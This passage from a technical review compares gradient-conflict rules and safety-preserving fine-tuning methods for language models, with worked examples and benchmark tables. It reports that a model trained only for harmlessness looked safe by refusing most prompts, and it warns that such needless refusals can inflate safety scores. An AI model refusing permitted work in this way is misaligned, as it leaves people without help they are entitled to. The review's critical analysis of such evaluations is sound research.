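The simplest alternative to projection is to minimize a weighted sum of the losses for both goals, trying several weights and keeping the best result. Since 2022, researchers have disputed whether any rule for handling conflicting gradients does better. The early evidence comes mostly from image and translation models, but the same doubt applies to language models, because inventors of new methods often tested the weighted sum at only one setting.

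### Choosing new weights at every step

Besides PCGrad, the dispute involves two rules that look for a compromise between gradients. One is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) adapted to deep networks. It takes the shortest vector among all the weighted averages of the gradients:

minimize ‖Σ αᵢgᵢ‖² subject to αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢ = 1

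If the shortest vector is zero, no direction lowers every loss at once, and training stops. Otherwise, a small step in the opposite direction to the vector lowers every loss, and the losses with non-zero weights all fall by the same amount.

The other rule, CAGrad, comes from *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021). It starts at the average gradient g₀ and searches nearby for the direction that helps the worst-off task most:

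maximize minᵢ ⟨gᵢ, d⟩ subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖

The number c, between 0 and 1, limits how far the step may depart from the average. Setting it to 0 gives ordinary training.

The table shows the results of applying both rules to the earlier two-weight model, with an alignment gradient of (3, 1), a skill gradient of (−2, 1), a learning rate of 0.1 and c = 0.4.

| Rule | Vector the step goes against | Weights on alignment and skill | Change in alignment loss | Change in skill loss |
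|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| MGDA | (0, 1) | 0.4 and 0.6 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| CAGrad | (0.1, 1.2) | 0.5 and 0.7 | −0.15 | −0.10 |

Each step of MGDA or CAGrad is a weighted sum of the two gradients, in any number of dimensions. The methods therefore differ from ordinary weighted training only in choosing new weights at every step. If the losses are convex, this doesn't improve the final result, because suitable fixed weights can reach any trade-off that can't be improved on one task without hurting the other. Neural network losses are not convex, so only experiments can show whether changing the weights helps.

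Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into two languages at once. They varied the share of each language in the training data from 10% to 90%, which has the same effect as varying the loss weights, and tuned the learning rate for every method. For French with Chinese, and for French with German, MGDA, PCGrad and three other rules all gave results on the same trade-off curve as fixed weights. In most runs, the weights set by these rules hardly changed during training.

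With French and Romanian, fixed weights did better on new text than every special rule. Romanian had only 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French, and a split of about 30 to 70 worked best. The special rules stayed close to equal weights.

Xin and colleagues also showed that careless tuning can easily make the wrong method look best. Researchers often try three learning rates, each ten times the last. Shifting the starting point of such a grid changed the best score 6 to 7 times as much as changing the random seed did, so running more seeds doesn't make up for a poorly tuned baseline. The special rules were also slow. MGDA cut training speed from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. A model with four times as many layers, trained on a plain weighted sum of the losses, ran slightly faster than MGDA and improved the whole trade-off curve.

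Even equal weights can be enough. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, by Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, tested minimizing the plain sum of the losses with standard remedies for overfitting, such as dropout and early stopping. No special rule consistently beat this on their image and reinforcement learning tests. Kurin and colleagues suspect that the special rules mainly reduce overfitting, but the Romanian result doesn't fit that explanation well. Neither their tests nor the translation tests included CAGrad.

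### Which projection methods does this affect?

The critique applies directly to SafeGrad. When the customer's gradient u conflicts with the safety gradient s, SafeGrad's update works out as

u′ + ρs = u + (ρ + |⟨u, s⟩| / ‖s‖²) s = u + (ρ + r|cos φ|) s

where r is the length of u divided by the length of s. This is a weighted sum whose safety weight rises under conflict. If u is 20 times as long as s and the cosine is −0.05, SafeGrad with ρ = 1 takes the same step as ordinary training with a safety weight of 2. The right comparison is therefore a sweep of fixed safety weights with the same KL loss, which Yi and colleagues don't report.

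Each OGPSA step is also a weighted sum, but unusually, it gives a skill a negative weight when safety training would improve that skill, which removes the improvement. The most similar simple method is replay, which Sun and colleagues tested with only one mixture of data.

The critique applies less to null-space methods such as NSPO and GuardSpace, because they multiply the gradient by a matrix and the result is generally not a weighted sum of loss gradients. They can also preserve a behaviour without training on it. But NSPO still needs a fair comparison with the KL penalty, which Niu and colleagues appear to have tested at only one strength.

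### Balancing gradient lengths

Two papers apply these rules to helpfulness and harmlessness in language models. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses MGDA's tendency to let the objective with the smallest gradient dominate the step. With gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1), MGDA's vector is about (0.1, 0.99), which points almost entirely in the second objective's direction. The paper's method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p before applying MGDA. With p = 1, the vector becomes (0.5, 0.5).

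With two objectives and p = 1, GAPO doesn't resolve conflicts in any real sense. For two gradients u and v of length one,

‖αu + (1 − α)v‖² = 1 − 2α(1 − α)(1 − cos φ)

This is smallest at α = ½ for any angle φ, so GAPO always gives the two normalized gradients equal weight. Its update is a weighted sum in which each objective's weight is inversely proportional to the length of its gradient.

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with reinforcement learning, using one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The same two reward models then scored the answers.

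| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.24 |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.48 |
| Both rewards, adaptive weights | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.79 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.64 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.82 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.19 |

GAPO improved on MGDA in both respects, which suggests that balancing the gradient lengths helps. The table has no run with fixed reward weights, but a separate comparison includes them at four settings, from 20% to 80% helpfulness. In that comparison, a version of GAPO with user-chosen weights did better at the two balanced settings, and ordinary weighted rewards did slightly better at the two extreme ones. All the methods used the same learning rate, even though normalizing the gradients can change the step size. The results are therefore weak evidence that GAPO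 beats a well-tuned weighted sum, and they provide no evidence for projection.

### A fairer test of conflict handling

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the weighted sum under more favourable conditions. Its method, RACO, applies CAGrad to a separate DPO loss for each objective. The user sets the weights, and RACO corrects the weighted gradient towards the objective that is doing worst. It also limits each objective's share of the correction to the weight the user gave it.

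Suppose the user gives alignment a weight of 0.8 and the skill 0.2 in the two-weight model. The weighted gradient is (2, 1), and a step against it lowers the alignment loss by 0.7 and raises the skill loss by 0.3. With c = 0.4, RACO changes the vector to (1.2, 1.4), which lowers the alignment loss by 0.5 and raises the skill loss by 0.1. Ordinary training with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 would take the same step. RACO's limit has no effect here because the whole correction comes from the skill gradient, and RACO then rescales the correction to a fixed length.

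A user who asks for an 80/20 balance may therefore get something closer to 57/43, so comparing RACO with a weighted sum at the same stated weights would be misleading. Chen and colleagues instead ran both at five settings and compared the resulting trade-off curves. On summaries that had to be both good and short, RACO had the best curve with both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The two goals conflicted completely in 60% of the training pairs, because the better summary was also the longer one.

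The RACO paper's theory doesn't explain why the final model should be better. RACO provably converges to points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero, which are the same points that ordinary weighted training is meant to reach. In the paper's small worked example, RACO had the lower weighted loss after one step (0.39 against 0.42), but ordinary weighted training had the lower one after 100 steps (0.20 against 0.22). RACO may thus help mainly when training is short. Its correction can also lengthen a step by up to a factor of 1 + c, and c was set separately for each group of models, at values from 0.4 to 0.8. A learning-rate sweep for ordinary weighted training would show whether longer steps explain part of the gain.

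The safety results are less convincing. Chen and colleagues trained four 4-billion-parameter models on helpfulness and harmlessness, then used GPT-5.1 to compare RACO's answers with those of two other methods, including the weighted sum. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won all eight comparisons, with win rates from 53% to 77%. With equal weights, it won five of eight. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 83 prompts in which ties count as half. With so few prompts, a win rate below about 61% could easily be chance, and most of the results are below that.

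Stronger evidence for conflict handling comes from a task unrelated to safety. In *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on eight languages. They applied MGDA, CAGrad and PCGrad separately to each block of weights, because conflicts between languages were concentrated in certain layers. Average scores across the eight languages were 0.8 to 1.8 points higher than with ordinary training on equal amounts of each language.

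The rules also helped the models keep an existing skill. Qwen3-8B scored 81.8 on reading comprehension before fine-tuning and 76.6 after balanced training. It scored 78.4 with CAGrad, 77.9 with MGDA and 78.2 with PCGrad, the only projection rule of the three. The similar scores suggest that the benefit doesn't depend on projection. The main results compare the rules only with equal language weights, whereas Xin and colleagues tried many fixed weights to find the best.

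### Safe LoRA in other hands

Reruns by other groups are valuable because inventors have an interest in their own method doing well. In *SafeMERGE* (2025), Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues reran Safe LoRA on two Llama and two Qwen models after fine-tuning each on GSM8K math problems and on biomedical questions. The table shows the percentage of answers to the harmful requests in DirectHarm that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe, averaged over the two tasks.

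| Model | Before | LoRA | SafeInstr | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.00 | 20.15 | 9.85 | 10.45 | 7.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.30 | 25.90 | 12.15 | 15.90 | 8.95 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 18.20 | 25.65 | 13.10 | 20.90 | 8.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.20 | 21.15 | 12.80 | 18.25 | 10.60 |

Safe LoRA made every model safer than plain LoRA did, but SafeInstr, which only mixes safety examples into the training data, produced the safer model in seven of the eight runs. Safe LoRA was slightly more accurate on the new tasks, averaging 71.0% against 70.3% for SafeInstr. Since Safe LoRA uses no safety examples, it may be the better choice when a developer has none.

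SafeMERGE uses the same cosine test as Safe LoRA to find suspicious updates, but it blends them with the updates of a model trained on safe answers instead of projecting them. It was safer than Safe LoRA in all eight runs and had about the same average accuracy. So the cosine test can be useful even without projection, and it may account for some of Safe LoRA's benefit. The comparison isn't quite fair to projection, because the blended updates bring in extra safety training, and Djuhera and colleagues were testing their own method.

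They also tried choosing the updates by distance instead of by cosine. On Llama-3.1, this left 17.4% of answers harmful, compared with 8.8% for the cosine test, and math accuracy fell to 42.1%, compared with 73.8% for the untrained model. Blending had badly damaged this model, so the comparison is a poor test of which measure finds the unsafe updates.

### When lost ability distorts a safety score

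Safety scores mean little without a measure of ability, because a model that can't do much may look safe by giving no useful help. In the GAPO experiments, the model trained only on harmlessness gave harmless answers 99% of the time, but it did so by refusing most prompts.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA and Safe LoRA, trying several settings and up to five passes through the data. They chose among the fine-tuned models by accuracy on the new task, as a developer normally would. They then asked the models 1,840 harmful questions and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers.

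Choosing the safest version of a model can mean choosing one that learned little. The safest Safe LoRA version of Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers only 2.5% of the time, but its accuracy on GSM8K math problems was 49.7%, up from 45.9% for the original model. Plain LoRA reached 68.5%, so this version kept only about a sixth of the gain. The most accurate Safe LoRA version reached 67.8% and gave harmful answers 3.2% of the time, compared with 6.9% for plain LoRA.

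They also found that lost ability can make a model look dangerous. After training on multiple-choice science questions, some models answered harmful requests with a single letter. These answers were useless, but Llama Guard often classified them as unsafe. For one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the harmful score was 48.7% with plain LoRA and 5.8% with Safe LoRA, probably in large part because the answers with Safe LoRA were more coherent.

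Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't recalculate the scores without the incoherent answers, but their results allow a rough correction. Two of the four tasks, multiple-choice science and yes-or-no reading questions, train models to give very short answers. The table compares each method's average over the four models with and without those two tasks, using the most accurate version of each method.

| Tasks | Accuracy, LoRA (%) | Accuracy, Safe LoRA (%) | Harmful, LoRA (%) | Harmful, Safe LoRA (%) |
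|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 76.7 | 76.3 | 12.9 | 8.2 |
| Without short-answer tasks | 67.0 | 66.4 | 8.5 | 7.0 |

Safe LoRA still leads on safety, but by 1.5 points instead of 4.7. The results behind that average also vary widely between models. On longer science questions with written reasoning, Safe LoRA lowered accuracy on both Llama models and made the larger one more harmful, but it improved both accuracy and safety on the smaller Qwen model.

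The advantage was small partly because there was little damage to prevent. Safety usually got worse in the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered, while accuracy kept rising. A defence can therefore look more useful if researchers stop training early. Measured safety also depends on the test. After GSM8K training, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another.

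### Freezing weights

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues compared WSR-Tune, their method of freezing weights in rotated coordinates, with several other methods on models of up to 13 billion parameters. Freezing a coordinate removes its part of every update, so WSR-Tune is a form of projection. The table shows four models after training on GSM8K, with attack success averaged over direct requests and three types of jailbreak.

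| Model | Attack success (%), no protection | SafeInstr | AsFT | WSR-Tune | Math (%), no protection | SafeInstr | AsFT | WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.78 | 13.55 | 5.27 | 6.90 | 41.17 | 38.44 | 19.71 | 38.99 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.04 | 5.82 | 0.86 | 1.35 | 45.94 | 46.55 | 28.43 | 49.58 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.62 | 6.66 | 3.72 | 2.68 | 67.32 | 67.70 | 71.57 | 70.81 |
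| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 5.37 | 8.47 | 4.77 | 4.99 | 69.75 | 70.89 | 36.62 | 70.81 |

WSR-Tune had a lower attack success rate than SafeInstr on all four models, with similar or better math scores. Kim and colleagues set the learning rate separately for each method, which makes the comparison fairer than most.

In an ablation on Llama-2-7B, freezing the most safety-relevant weights without rotating them achieved 84% of WSR-Tune's improvement in safety. This simpler method lowered attack success from 20.78% to 9.17% and kept math accuracy at 40.41%, slightly higher than WSR-Tune's. Rotation mattered much more in the paper's experiment with a safety-tuned version of the same model, so its value seems to depend on the starting model.

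AsFT made the Llama models very safe but seems to have stopped them from learning. The comparison also included SafeDelta, which corrects the weights after training. It scored 19.79% in math on the 7-billion-parameter model and 28.43% on the larger one, where AsFT scored the same. Both methods probably left the models nearly unchanged. This supports the earlier suspicion that AsFT works mainly by keeping the update small, although AsFT didn't prevent learning on Qwen.

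### How good is the evidence?

The table compares the evidence for the main methods. A matched run uses the same data and training method but leaves out the projection or constraint.

| Method | Matched run? | Needless refusals in main results? | Repeated runs? | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGPSA | Yes | No | No error bars | 8B |
| NSPO | Partly: training length may differ | No | Three | 8B |
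| SafeGrad | No | No | Unclear | 8B |
| GuardSpace | Yes | No | Unclear | 9B |
| SaLoRA | Partly: starting weights differ | No | Unclear | 13B |
| Safe LoRA | Yes, but none that deletes the same updates | No | Unclear | 8B |
| AsFT | Yes, but none with a plain size penalty | No | Unclear | 9B |
| CSULoRA | Yes, but none with uniform shrinking | No | No | 4B |
| NB-LoRA | Yes | No safety tests | Unclear | 3B |
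| WSR-Tune | Yes, and one that freezes unrotated weights | No | Unclear | 13B |

GuardSpace provides the clearest evidence that projection itself protects safety, and NB-LoRA provides similarly clear evidence that it protects mathematical skill. Neither result shows that projection beats a well-tuned weighted sum, because the matched runs compare projection only with no protection.

The lack of tests for needless refusals also makes comparisons with simpler methods harder to interpret, since a method could score better on safety by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

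Evidence from larger models is thin. The one much larger test, of SAVeR² on DeepSeek-R1, had no matched run.
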